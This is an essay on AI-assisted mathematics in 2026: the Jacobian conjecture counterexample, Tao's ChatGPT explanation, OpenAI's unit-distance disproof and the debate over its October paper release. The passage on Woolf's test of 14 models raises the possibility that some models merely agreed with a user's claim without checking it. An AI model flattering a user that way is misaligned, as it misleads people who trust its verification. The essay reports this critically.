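A change of variables makes the calculation manageable by hand. Wherever x is not zero, let t = y + 1/x and write w for f₃. Substituting these into the other two outputs gives

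f₁ = t² + t/x − wt³

f₂ = 4t + 2/x − 3wt²

The map now splits into two steps, from (x, y, z) to (x, t, w) and from there to the three outputs. Its Jacobian determinant is the product of the determinants of the two steps.

In the first step, x does not change, t changes at the same rate as y, and w changes by −x³ for each unit of z. The determinant is −x³. In the second step, w does not change, so only the derivatives of f₁ and f₂ with respect to x and t matter. They give

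(−t/x²)(4 − 6wt) − (2t + 1/x − 3wt²)(−2/x²) = 2/x³.

The product is −2. This argument doesn't cover x = 0, where 1/x is undefined, but the determinant is a polynomial that equals −2 wherever x is nonzero, so it must also equal −2 when x is zero.

Computer-checked versions appeared almost at once. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Fortune that someone had already checked the result in Lean by the time he woke up the next morning. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) used a different proof assistant, Isabelle, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They wrote the proof with AI assistance, but Isabelle checked the final version. The proof covers the determinant, the three points and the absence of a polynomial inverse. It also covers every dimension above three, where the counterexample keeps Alpöge's three outputs and leaves the additional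 coordinates unchanged.

### Why a blind search would probably have failed

Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University thought the counterexample mostly showed that there are "a lot of polynomials", which are hard for people to check unaided. This is true, but Tao's rough count suggests that checking more polynomials would not have been enough to find the counterexample.

The map has degree 7, so its derivatives have degree at most 6. Each term of the determinant is a product of three derivatives, so the determinant could have degree as high as 18. A polynomial of degree 18 in three variables has 1,330 coefficients, and all of them except the constant term must be zero, which gives 1,329 conditions. The map consists of three polynomials with 120 coefficients each, and these 360 coefficients are far too few to expect a solution by chance. Even if each coefficient could be only −1, 0 or 1, there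 would be more than 10¹⁷¹ maps to try.

The count doesn't prove that solutions are rare, since every invertible polynomial map meets the same conditions and one can construct any number of them. These maps meet the conditions because of how they are built, and a successful search for a counterexample would also have to rely on some structure.

Van den Essen, one of the early doubters, later showed how simple that structure could be. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) describes how he started from the polynomial x + x²y. Its partial derivatives, 1 + 2xy and x², are never zero at the same point, which is necessary for any component of a map with constant nonzero Jacobian determinant. But the polynomial factors as x(1 + xy), and no component of an invertible map can factor. Extending such a polynomial to a full map with constant nonzero determinant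 would therefore give a counterexample.

Van den Essen doubted that x + x²y would work as the third component, so he tried x + x²y + x³z. This led to Alpöge's map, up to rescaling of the variables. He then noticed that replacing y with y − xz turns the third component back into x + x²y, so the simpler polynomial would have worked too. It helped that he already knew a counterexample existed in three dimensions, but his derivation uses only elementary mathematics. This suggests that people could have found the map without a computer if they had tried a polynomial of the right form.

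### Attempts to reconstruct the route

Several people wanted to see a *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. SonOfLilit, in *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, tried to recreate one with two instances of Fable. The first saw the counterexample and wrote instructions for finding it without giving it away. The second tried to follow them. SonOfLilit had the first remove details if the second succeeded and give better hints if it got lost.

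The instructions that eventually worked recommended looking in three dimensions for a three-to-one map, meaning that a typical output comes from three different inputs. They also recommended ignoring the standard reductions to degree 3, which make a simple example complicated. A theorem of Andrew Campbell rules out two-to-one maps, though SonOfLilit vaguely recalled it as a result of Euler's. The main idea was to combine two maps whose determinants are x and a constant divided by x, so that the factors of x cancel. The hand calculation above does the same with −x³ and 2/x³.

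Making the determinants cancel is easy if division is allowed. The map (x, y) → (x², y/(2x)) has determinant 2x × 1/(2x) = 1, and it sends both (1, 2) and (−1, −2) to (1, 1). This map isn't a counterexample, because it is undefined at x = 0. Alpöge's map is remarkable because all the divisions by x disappear from the final formulas.

Anatoli Vitushkin published more elaborate examples with division in 1999. On the forum Hacker News, j2kun quoted a Claude response describing one of them as "almost certainly" the seed of the new map. The guess is plausible, but Claude had no access to Alpöge's session in that conversation. SonOfLilit's experiment shows that Fable can find the map with suitable hints, but those hints came from a model that had seen the answer. Alpöge may have given much better guidance than those hints, or none.

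### Woolf's test of 14 models

For a short time, the counterexample was also a good test of how models react to a surprising but true statement. Their training data ended before July 2026, so they had learned that the conjecture was open. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), a blogger describes asking Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before the counterexample. Claude replied that the premise was wrong, because nobody had found a counterexample.

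That question did not include the map. The programmer Max Woolf gave 14 models the full formula, the determinant and the three points, writing as a user who thought they had found a counterexample. None of the models could search the web.

| Response | Models |
|---|---|
| Confirmed the counterexample (7) | GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.7 Max, Muse Spark 1.1, Seed 2.0 Lite |
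| Rejected it (5) | GLM 5.2, Nemotron 3 Ultra, Mercury 2, North Mini Code, Laguna XS 2.1 |
| Asked for more information (1) | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Ran out of space before answering (1) | MiniMax M3 |

The five models that rejected the map worked through the problem and argued that the determinant was not constant. Since the determinant is −2 everywhere, each must have made a mistake, although Woolf lacked the mathematical background to find it. A user who trusted one of these models would have discarded a correct solution to a famous problem. The user could at least have checked the claim about the determinant, whereas Claude's reply to the blogger relied only on what was known when its training ended.

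Woolf then told the models that the formula had appeared when a cat jumped on the keyboard. Their conclusions were mostly similar, but MiniMax M3 answered this time and did not mention the conjecture.

The test would have been more informative if it had included a false counterexample. Padhi's protocol calls for a variant that ought to fail, which can be made here by changing a single coefficient. Without it, nobody can tell how many of the seven models checked the determinant properly and how many just agreed with the user.

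### The dispute over an unfinished draft

Alexander Borisov, Ofer Gabber and Adrian Vasiu had been working for some time on polynomial maps whose determinant never vanishes. Their unfinished draft of January 14, 2025 went online two days later on a website of the French institute IHES, without Vasiu's knowledge. In a statement that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on the social network Mathstodon, Vasiu writes of the draft that, to his understanding, "after 18 months it became a feed of the AI models."

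Vasiu complained mainly about write-ups that appeared after Alpöge's post. On July 20, the website ulam.ai published a seven-page AI-generated paper about a three-dimensional counterexample. Vasiu asserted that it borrowed notation and concepts from the draft. Three days later, a graduate student sent him a 37-page document that an AI had produced when asked how the seven-page paper related to the draft. The document explains the counterexample in terms of the three mathematicians' framework.

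The longer document is weak evidence that the draft influenced the discovery, because the student had asked for a connection and a model can often explain a result within a framework that played no part in finding it. Shared notation in the seven-page paper would be better evidence, but only about that paper. Determining whether Fable used the draft would require knowing what was in its training data or what it wrote during Alpöge's session, and neither is public.

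Alpöge responded that Borisov, Gabber and Vasiu should receive credit for their foundational work to the extent that it came close to the result. This principle is reasonable, but it doesn't settle how close their work came. Rajagopal's contribution to the sumset proof was much easier to establish because ChatGPT's construction openly followed his paper and he could compare the two line by line.

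The 37-page document also led Vasiu to correct a typo in the statement of one theorem before he and his coauthors released their paper in September.

### Two variables

*On endomorphisms of affine spaces and the Jacobian problem* (Borisov, Gabber and Vasiu, 2026) also deals with number systems in which some prime p equals zero. Keller's conjecture fails there even in one variable. When 2 = 0, for instance, x² + x has derivative 1 but sends both 0 and 1 to 0. Kossivi Adjamagbo had proposed adding a condition to exclude such cases, and the paper gives counterexamples to his version in every dimension above one.

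Other mathematicians quickly extended Alpöge's result over the ordinary complex numbers. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) constructs maps in four and five dimensions that are not just the original with unchanged coordinates added. In one of them, a typical output comes from twelve inputs. Gao credits himself with the main idea and Claude Fable 5 with help on the proofs and the writing.

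None of this settles the two-variable case, which theHigherGeometer still described as open in September 2026. Adding coordinates to a counterexample gives counterexamples in more variables, but there is no general way to remove coordinates to get one in fewer. Imitating Alpöge's map directly would not work either, because it is three-to-one, and S. Yu. Orevkov proved in the 1980s that no three-to-one polynomial map in two variables has a constant nonzero Jacobian determinant. A two-variable counterexample would need more than three inputs for each typical output and a degree above 100.

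The formula also did not explain why a counterexample exists in three dimensions. Andy Jiang of Academia Sinica in Taiwan posted a geometric explanation within a day of the announcement and credited it to GPT. Tao then began working through it with ChatGPT.

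## Terence Tao's conversation with ChatGPT about the counterexample

Tao, whose background is in analysis, wanted an explanation of Alpöge's map that relied on few coincidences and little algebraic geometry. He discussed the problem with ChatGPT and published his explanation on his blog on July 21, 2026, two days after the announcement. He also shared the ChatGPT transcript, *Jacobian Conjecture Counterexample*, which some readers thought resembled a conversation between colleagues.

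*Brute intelligence*, an essay about AI and problem-solving, calls the conversation "long and nauseatingly dense" and quotes two of Tao's questions in full. Readers in an online discussion among programmers said Tao asked short, specialized questions and kept proposing simplifications. They said he also gave ChatGPT a PDF to read, and that it wrote some code. About halfway through, he apparently ran into a paywall, activated the Pro version and asked ChatGPT to keep looking for a geometric explanation. Tao doesn't say which model he used. Many of these readers admitted they could not follow the mathematics, so their accounts are more reliable about what happened than about who was right.

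### A symmetry in the formula

One of the quoted questions uses Alpöge's formula directly. Multiplying x by a number λ, dividing y by λ and dividing z by λ² leaves the products r = xy and u = x²z unchanged and multiplies the three outputs by λ⁻², λ⁻¹ and λ. Tao's question uses the letters r and u, and these definitions fit what he wrote. Setting λ = −1 changes the signs of x and y, which relates two of the three points in Alpöge's post.

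Each output is therefore a power of x times a polynomial in r and u:

f₁ = p/x², where p = (1 + r)³u + r²(1 + r)(4 + 3r)

f₂ = q/x, where q = r + 3(1 + r)²u + 3r²(4 + 3r)

f₃ = xs, where s = 2 − 3r − u

Tao wrote that this seemed to turn the three-dimensional Jacobian into "a sort of twisted 2d jacobian". He asked whether there was a general theory of such things and why the map used those particular powers of λ.

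He was right about the Jacobian. The powers of x cancel, and the determinant becomes

−2p J(q, s) + q J(p, s) + s J(p, q),

where J is the ordinary two-variable Jacobian determinant in r and u. At r = u = 0, for example, p and q are zero, s is 2 and J(p, q) is −1, which gives −2, as it should.

The symmetry makes the map's existence much less surprising. A rough count that ignored the symmetry gave 1,329 conditions on 360 coefficients. With the symmetry, the determinant has degree at most 6 in two variables, so only 27 of its coefficients have to vanish. Polynomials p, q and s of the same degrees have 25 coefficients to choose, leaving out terms that would put x in a denominator. The count doesn't explain why a solution exists or why the map is three-to-one.

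### One cubic, three factorizations

The explanation for that came from a different representation of the map, which Andy Jiang had found using GPT and which Tao's post links to. In Jiang's version, an input is one point and an unordered pair of points on a line (with an extra point at infinity), and the map combines them into an unordered triple. Each triple of distinct points comes from three inputs, because any of the three could have been the single point.

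Tao restates this in terms of multiplying polynomials. Take a linear polynomial L = az + bw and a quadratic polynomial Q = cz² + dzw + ew². Their product is a cubic such as

z²w − w³/4 = w(z − w/2)(z + w/2).

This cubic has three linear factors. Any of them could be L, with the product of the other two as Q. Multiplication is therefore three-to-one, except that doubling L and halving Q also leaves the product unchanged.

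To remove this extra freedom, Tao uses the *resultant* of L and Q, which is a²e − abd + b²c. It is zero exactly when L and Q have a root in common. Multiplying L by λ and dividing Q by λ multiplies the resultant by λ, so for each factorization without a common root, exactly one choice makes it equal to 1. For the cubic above, this gives:

| L | Q | Input to Alpöge's map |
|---|---|---|
| w | z² − w²/4 | (0, 0, −1/4) |
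| z − w/2 | zw + w²/2 | (1, −3/2, 13/2) |
| −z − w/2 | −zw + w²/2 | (−1, 3/2, 13/2) |

The three inputs are the points in Alpöge's post. The map sends them all to the same point because they are three factorizations of one cubic. The first output of the map is the coefficient of w³, and the other two are twice the coefficients of zw² and z³, so this cubic corresponds to (−1/4, 0, 0). The input x is the coefficient a of z in L. One reader's summary of the conversation includes the question of why x satisfies a cubic equation. The table suggests that this is because x has one value for each linear factor.

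Requiring the resultant to be 1 also makes the map locally invertible. A small change in the cubic moves its roots only slightly, and the root of L is different from both roots of Q, so one can still tell which root belongs to L. It doesn't matter if the two roots of Q coincide, because only their product is needed. The argument therefore shows, without using a determinant, that the map is locally invertible and three-to-one.

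Gao credits David Speyer with another geometric picture, in which the map sweeps out the tangent lines of a curve. If one fixes the third output, the other two give a point in a plane, and each tangent line through that point corresponds to an input. When the third output is 0, the curve is the parabola f₂² = 16f₁. Two tangents pass through (−1/4, 0), touching the parabola at (1/4, 2) and (1/4, −2), and they correspond to the inputs with x = −1 and x = 1. The remaining input, with x = 0, corresponds to a tangent at infinity. Gao's higher-dimensional counterexamples use the same idea, which allows a typical output to have as many inputs as one likes.

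### From five coefficients to three variables

The polynomials L and Q have five coefficients between them, and fixing the resultant leaves a four-dimensional space of inputs. A counterexample needs inputs that fill ordinary space, with coordinates that can take any values, and this four-dimensional space is not equivalent to ordinary four-dimensional space. Tao therefore keeps only the factorizations whose product has 1 as its coefficient of z²w. The inputs then satisfy two equations:

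a²e − abd + b²c = 1

ad + bc = 1

Tao could see why the Jacobian determinant in five dimensions was a power of the resultant. In the other question in *Brute intelligence*, he asked why this step, fixing two quantities at 1 and eliminating two variables, left a power of x. He wondered whether the matrix of derivatives was block-diagonal, and wrote that he would have expected something like a Schur complement, the matrix that remains after eliminating some of the variables.

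One can work out the answer by hand. The five-dimensional map sends the coefficients of L and Q to the four coefficients of their product and the resultant. Its determinant is, up to sign, the square of the resultant, which is 1 here. Eliminating d and e divides this by the determinant of the two equations with respect to d and e, which is a × a² = a³ because the second equation doesn't contain e. The result is 1/a³, up to sign. A Schur complement does the same division, so Tao's expectation was right. The matrix isn't block-diagonal, but the elimination is simple because the part involving d and e is triangular.

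It remains to find coordinates for the solutions that work even when a is zero. In that case the equations become b²c = 1 and bc = 1, so b and c must both be 1, while d and e can be anything. Tao therefore writes

b = 1 + ay

c = 1 − (3/2)ay + a²z

with y and z as new variables. The equations give e = (1 + b − 2b²c)/a², and the coefficient −3/2 is the only one for which the numerator is divisible by a². The formula for d also becomes a polynomial. Every choice of a, y and z now gives exactly one solution, so the solutions are equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. The change of coordinates has determinant a³, which cancels the 1/a³. The resulting map is Alpöge's, up to rescaling.

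### The request for a geometric reason

Tao's explanation still relies on the fact that these two equations describe ordinary three-dimensional space, which he verifies but doesn't really explain. He calls it a "miracle" that when a = 0 the equations have only one solution for b and c, although a general count would allow six. After activating Pro, he asked ChatGPT to keep looking for a geometric explanation "that avoids coordinates or other unmotivated constructions".

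ChatGPT apparently didn't find a geometric explanation that satisfied Tao, because the post uses coordinates for this step and says that he has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation". A reader complaining about mathematical jargon quoted part of one of ChatGPT's answers. The answer outlines a plan for a proof through an associated graded ring, a simplified version of a ring that can be easier to study. It leaves the hard part as a condition, describing what "one might prove" if certain elements of the simpler ring had suitable counterparts in the original.

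The post specifies exactly which slices work. Fixing one coefficient is one way to choose a slice, and Tao describes the general choice by a cubic polynomial in two derivatives. The slice works only when exactly two of the polynomial's three roots are the same. Jiang's post had already given the equivalent geometric condition, about how a plane touches a curve.

Remy van Dobben de Bruyn, working without AI, published a better, nearly coordinate-free explanation on a blog on July 23. In August, *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line whose complement is affine* (van Dobben de Bruyn, 2026) gave a general theorem that includes the counterexample as a special case.

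In this account, once the root of L is fixed, the possible quadratics Q, up to scaling, form a plane. Two lines must be removed from it. The line ad + bc = 0 is removed because the product LQ must have a z²w term, and the line a²e − abd + b²c = 0 is removed because Q must not share a root with L. If a is nonzero, the lines are different because only the second equation contains e, but if a is zero, both equations reduce to c = 0. The lines therefore coincide for exactly one root of L. By the theorem, this is exactly what is needed for all the remaining pairs together to form ordinary three-dimensional space.

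Part of the proof is a count of points. In a finite number system with N elements, ordinary three-dimensional space has N³ points. If the two lines coincide for m roots of L, the space of inputs has N³ + (m − 1)N points, so m must be 1 for the counts to match. When Tao's three roots are all different, the lines never coincide and the counts differ. When all three are the same, one of the surfaces to be removed splits into two pieces, which also rules out that case. The count only excludes the other slices, and proving that the remaining one works takes a longer argument.

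### From the conversation to the post

In both the second quoted question and the post, Tao sets the resultant and one coefficient of the cubic equal to 1. Otherwise, the post uses little of what he raised in the two quoted questions. He mentions the scaling symmetry but barely uses it, and he proves local invertibility by following the roots, so he doesn't need the Jacobians he had asked about. The questions may still have helped him decide which parts of the structure mattered.

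Tao also organized the argument around three goals: the map should be locally injective (sending nearby inputs to different outputs), it should not be globally injective, and its inputs should fill ordinary three-dimensional space. For the third goal, he writes that his background led him to replace the usual algebraic machinery with big-O notation, which analysts use to keep track of small error terms. This adaptation to a particular kind of reader is a large part of what the post adds to Jiang's explanation.

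In a note at the end of the post, Tao says that he used a chatbot to discuss the problem and "to confirm several of the calculations". The first version still misstated the number of conditions as 1,299, and he corrected it to 1,329 within an hour.

The factorization is also useful in number systems where 2 = 0. Alpöge's formula is not a counterexample there, because its determinant, −2, becomes zero. *An Explicit Characteristic-2 Counterexample to the Separable Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) starts from a linear polynomial times a quadratic one and imposes the same kind of normalization. The resulting map has determinant 1 and is three-to-one in these number systems.

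### Tool, colleague or student

One anonymous reader wrote that the model acted "very much like a colleague" in this conversation rather than as a tool. The reader apparently added that they had no knowledge of the field and might be setting the bar too low. Others compared ChatGPT to a professor talking to a talented student, or to the graduate students that professors have always tried out ideas with.

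ChatGPT sometimes qualified or corrected what Tao said. One reader counted two answers that meant "yes, but with caveats", one that mostly agreed but made a correction, and one that told Tao to be careful. The reader could not tell whether these objections were justified. In the two quoted questions, Tao's main guesses were right, and only his suggestion of a block-diagonal structure needed correcting. Another reader disliked how simple ChatGPT made everything sound, and thought it would stop doing so if Tao contradicted it more.

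The comparison with a colleague is most convincing in how Tao used the conversation. He tried out half-formed ideas, said what he had expected to see and asked why it wasn't there, as mathematicians do with each other. But as far as the accounts show, he chose the direction throughout. The main idea had come from Jiang's post, and Tao still lacked the geometric explanation he wanted when he published his own post.

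Several readers argued that only an expert could have had this conversation. One wrote that "without high math training you are not going to get the same information". Another said that decades of experience let them use AI for programming, but that they couldn't use it for theoretical physics because they couldn't evaluate the answers. A third worried that Tao's questions were suggestive enough to make the model invent things, leaving a lot to check. Someone replied that Tao could probably check an answer by reading it once.

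*Brute intelligence* argues that such models don't always need expert guidance, citing a result from that same week. The mathematician Dmitry Rybin used ChatGPT to disprove a different conjecture, about 30 years old. Rybin's opening instruction included the sentence "You should do a breakthrough", and the next three messages only urged the model to continue until it had a complete counterexample.

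That conclusion is reasonable for Rybin's problem, but Tao's task was different. A model can check whether a proposed counterexample works and try again if it doesn't. Tao already had a counterexample and wanted to understand it. Whether an explanation is satisfying depends partly on who is asking, so he had to judge that himself. Less expert readers can also ask for explanations that suit them. One reader, who mentioned having a doctorate in financial mathematics but knowing almost no algebraic geometry, recommended opening a copy of Tao's conversation and asking ChatGPT to explain it question by question, and was pleased with the result.

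## Proofs found by a company's model and explained afterwards by mathematicians

Tao directed his conversation with ChatGPT and could ask again when an answer didn't satisfy him. In May 2026, by contrast, nine mathematicians received a finished proof in which an OpenAI model had disproved one of Paul Erdős's favorite conjectures. They checked the proof, simplified it and explained why it worked.

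### Erdős's unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be the same distance apart, say 1. A row of points spaced 1 apart gives n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because most points have four nearest neighbors and each pair involves two points.

Longer distances on the same grid can give more pairs. Moving 1 across and 8 up covers a distance of √65, as does moving 4 across and 7 up. Reversing directions and swapping across with up gives 16 such moves, so a large grid shrunk until √65 becomes 1 has about 8n pairs at distance 1. The number 65 works well because it is 5 × 13, and both primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Multiplying by 17, another such prime, gives 1,105 and 32 moves. Each new prime of this kind doubles the number of moves but also makes them longer, so the grid needs more points.

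By balancing these effects, Erdős obtained n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. This eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of n, but the exponent falls towards 1 as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, so that for any fixed exponent above 1, such as 1.01, the number of pairs is below n raised to that exponent once n is large enough. The best proven upper bound, from 1984, is a constant times n^(4/3).

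Erdős offered $500 for a proof or disproof of the unit distance conjecture. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), Noga Alon says it is fair to assume that everyone working in combinatorial geometry has thought about the problem.

### How the disproof works

OpenAI (2026) announced the disproof on May 20. The company had been testing a new general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems. The model produced the mathematics in a single attempt, and people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the writing. For infinitely many n, the proof constructs n points with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs at distance 1, where δ is a fixed positive number.

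The proof generalizes Erdős's grid. The grid points can be treated as *Gaussian integers*, numbers a + bi in which a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. In this number system, 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 as (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor from each pair gives a move of length √65. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. There are four such products, and rotating each by quarter turns gives all 16 moves.

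Larger number systems, known as *number fields*, offer more choices. If one includes √3 as well as i, then 13 splits into the four factors (4 ± √3 ± i)/2. These form two pairs, so there are four ways to choose one factor from each. Two of these choices give the old moves 3 + 2i and 3 − 2i, and the other two give (7 + i√3)/2 and (7 − i√3)/2, which also have length √13.

The *degree* D of a number field is the number of coordinates needed to describe one of its members. It is 2 for the Gaussian integers and 4 once √3 is included. In a field of degree D, a prime can split into as many as D factors, which gives 2^(D/2) choices, but a higher degree also requires more points. Tao estimates both effects in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), on his blog What's new. With t primes of size about T, there are about 2^(Dt/2) moves and n ≈ T^(Dt/2) points, so each point has about n^(log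 2/log T) others at the right distance.

That exponent depends only on the size of the primes. Erdős kept the degree fixed, so he could get more moves only by using more primes. The added primes have to be larger and larger, so log 2/log T shrinks to zero. The model's proof keeps the primes fixed and lets the degree grow, so the exponent never shrinks.

The difficulty is that numbers in these larger systems may factor into primes in more than one way. The choices of factors then fall into classes, and only choices from the same class can be combined into usable moves. If there are far fewer classes than choices, at least one class contains many choices. The number of classes stays small enough if another quantity, the discriminant, grows only exponentially with the degree. A method of Golod and Shafarevich produces infinite sequences of fields with this property, and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna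 had already adapted it, for a different purpose, to make chosen primes split completely.

### Why experts had missed it

Most people who had worked on the conjecture had tried to prove it. Gowers, one of the nine mathematicians, had thought about it a little, but disproving it had never occurred to him. Arul Shankar noticed that most of the model's written reasoning, by contrast, was an attempt to construct a counterexample.

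Those who did look for one had little to encourage them. The natural first step is to replace the Gaussian integers with another fixed number field and take larger and larger sets of points. Will Sawin of Princeton points out that every such field gives the same bound as Erdős's grid, so nothing suggests that the choice of field matters. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly tried varying the field, but only among fields of bounded degree. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but considered this "a very scary dynamic" that often fails.

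Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For this proof, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalize Erdős's grid, and to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Sawin supplied the last hint and thought an expert might still need more. Gowers guesses that the full list is fairly short, because many of the ideas were already in the literature.

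Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if someone had assembled the same experts a month earlier to look for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's proof. But nobody had a particular reason to assemble them before the model produced that proof.

### Checking, simplifying and strengthening

Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney of OpenAI checked the proof, then asked Daniel Litt, who knew the number theory it used, to check it too. He was soon convinced. Victor Wang thinks the checking went smoothly partly because a complete argument fits into a few pages, and that people might have been less willing to check a longer one.

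The mathematicians then simplified the proof. The model had used many different primes, but Sawin noticed that one prime is enough if it occurs many times. Among the Gaussian integers, for instance, 5 × 13 offers four choices of factors, and so does 5 × 5 × 5, because one can use 2 + i zero, one, two or three times. Wang suggested building the sequence of fields in steps of degree 2 instead of 3, which also made the argument simpler.

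Alon and colleagues use only the prime 101, but their proof needs it to occur about 7.6 × 10¹⁷ times, so δ is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. The resulting bound refutes the conjecture but doesn't reach even 2n until n has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits.

Sawin wanted a more reasonable value of δ. He told Gizmodo, in *An OpenAI Model ‘Disproved’ a Famous Math Conjecture*, that he spent a whole weekend thinking about OpenAI's email. He said there was nothing wrong with the model's proof, but he had to change almost every step to make it efficient. For example, *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) counts a smaller set of classes and allows primes to split only partially, which makes suitable fields easier to find. His δ is a little over 0.014, and his paper is about as long as OpenAI's.

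Others improved the value of δ in public. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) cites shared data files and a discussion that began on the website MathOverflow the day after the announcement. By early July, δ had reached 0.0358. The upper limit on δ, known since 1984, is 1/3.

The idea also spread to other problems. By the end of May, Bloom (2026) had explained it together with a recent counterexample to a conjecture about sums and products of real numbers, in *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields*. Anthropic's Mythos model helped people find an easier construction for unit distances that uses only the square roots of ordinary primes. It gives a weaker bound but still beats Erdős's. Tao showed that it lies between the other two constructions, because both the degree and the number of primes grow. He writes that AI tools gave him initial summaries of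 the arguments and explained some basic algebraic number theory.

Thomas Bloom considers the model's original proof completely valid, but thinks the people who worked on it improved it significantly. He asks whether the proof helps mathematicians understand discrete geometry better, and answers with only "a moderated yes". It shows that number theory matters more in discrete geometry than they had suspected, but it introduces no powerful new geometric tools.

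The model's paper also failed to cite closely related work properly. Wood explains that readers assume a person who omits such references didn't know the earlier work, but this assumption doesn't hold for a model that is in some sense familiar with all of it. *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails* (Hulick, 2026) described the result as correct but a challenge to the norms of mathematics, partly because of the citation problem.

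### The release of October 6

In May, nine mathematicians worked on one proof. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples. Within four days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

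There was even less exchange than in May. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, along with summaries of the model's attempts.

Some of the papers also depend on others in the same release. One shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients (such as y² = x³ − 2), whether the equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known the corresponding result for whole-number solutions since 1970. The new proof is 62 pages long and relies on two other new results from the release, so anyone checking it has to check those as well.

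The next day, the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) called the release "a demonstration of power" and not of scholarship. The association said that mathematicians had not asked for this work, and urged them to stop working with OpenAI. It also accused the company of ignoring the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (2026), which is based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and had announced its creation in September. According to the association, the group opened its first statement by saying that AI companies should not test advanced mathematical problems on internal models.

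These objections concern the company's conduct more than the quality of the papers. In *This is normal bad work* (2026), Sophie Huiberts argues that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain it, including which steps are new and which are already known. The OpenAI papers fail this standard because they attribute ideas poorly, some lack promised code, and the proofs are very hard to follow. Huiberts adds that ChatGPT users had already found some of the results and were writing them up properly when OpenAI published first. An expert who gets a proof from a model takes on the same duty to explain it, so in these cases the release may have replaced a better account with a worse one.

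Huiberts would reject the papers, but other mathematicians decided to revise them. On October 24, a guest post on Tao's blog announced a public repository for the revised versions. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) write in *oai-math-revised* that OpenAI's papers "can be difficult to understand and can have incomplete citations". They invite anyone to help, from students and enthusiasts to professors, and ask for volunteers to review revisions in particular fields.

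### Cohn's argument about technical debt

Henry Cohn of MIT had described the underlying problem three weeks before the release. *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) takes its title from a programming term for the extra work that hastily written code creates later.

Cohn argues that mathematics is about understanding, because people who lack it cannot make good use of an answer or even ask the right question. To understand a written solution, readers have to work through its ideas and reconstruct them for themselves. His example is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture. Even if valid, it has had less impact than one would hope, because the mathematical community has not been able to fully understand it.

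Cohn also sees a list of open problems as an invitation to investigate a promising subject rather than a request for answers. Someone who accepts it benefits from other people's guidance and, in return, helps them understand the solution. When Maryna Viazovska solved a problem Cohn had worked on for years, he gained too, because her solution opened up work he could contribute to.

Current models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions. Cohn says they often produce "math slop", which may be correct and even contain important new ideas but is cryptic and needlessly complicated. Someone else then has to clean it up, and mathematicians give less credit for this work than for the discovery.

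A proof that nobody has yet explained can still be worth having if it provides something valuable and somebody explains it later. The unit distance proof meets both conditions. Wood observed that the experts would probably not have looked for a counterexample without it, and they had a short explanation ready when OpenAI announced the result. Less than two weeks after the October release, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had unpacked the release's most famous proof, about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Models can also help with the explaining, as they did when Tao studied the unit distance constructions. Cohn accepts that human work often goes through a slop stage too, although people try not to leave it there.

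This reply is convincing for famous problems, but Quanta Magazine contrasts the zeta function proof with other recent AI proofs, which experts had not explained. If every result needed nine mathematicians, the October release would require more than 3,300 contributions. Most results need less attention than a famous conjecture, but they also attract fewer volunteers. The problem can also grow when one proof relies on others. If either of the two results behind the 62-page proof is wrong, that proof will fail too. Cohn's objection therefore stands for most of the release until someone explains the proofs. The repository is meant to organize that work, but it may not attract experts easily unless mathematicians start giving more credit for it. Cohn expects them to do so, perhaps quickly.

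### Explaining a proof without questioning its author

Someone reading a colleague's proof can ask why it takes a particular route. Alon and colleagues could not explain why the model had built its fields in steps of degree 3 when steps of degree 2 were simpler, even after searching its written reasoning and finding one line about "nuisances" that disappear with degree 3. Gowers and Lackenby, by contrast, were able to put their follow-up questions and corrections to the systems that had produced their proofs.

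Lackenby and the AI co-mathematician had corrected each other, but Sawin and Wang improved OpenAI's unit distance proof without any response from the model that wrote it. The case therefore can't show whether the model would have accepted their changes or raised a good objection. The model did supply the decisive step, so it contributed more to the mathematics than the models did in most of the conversations.

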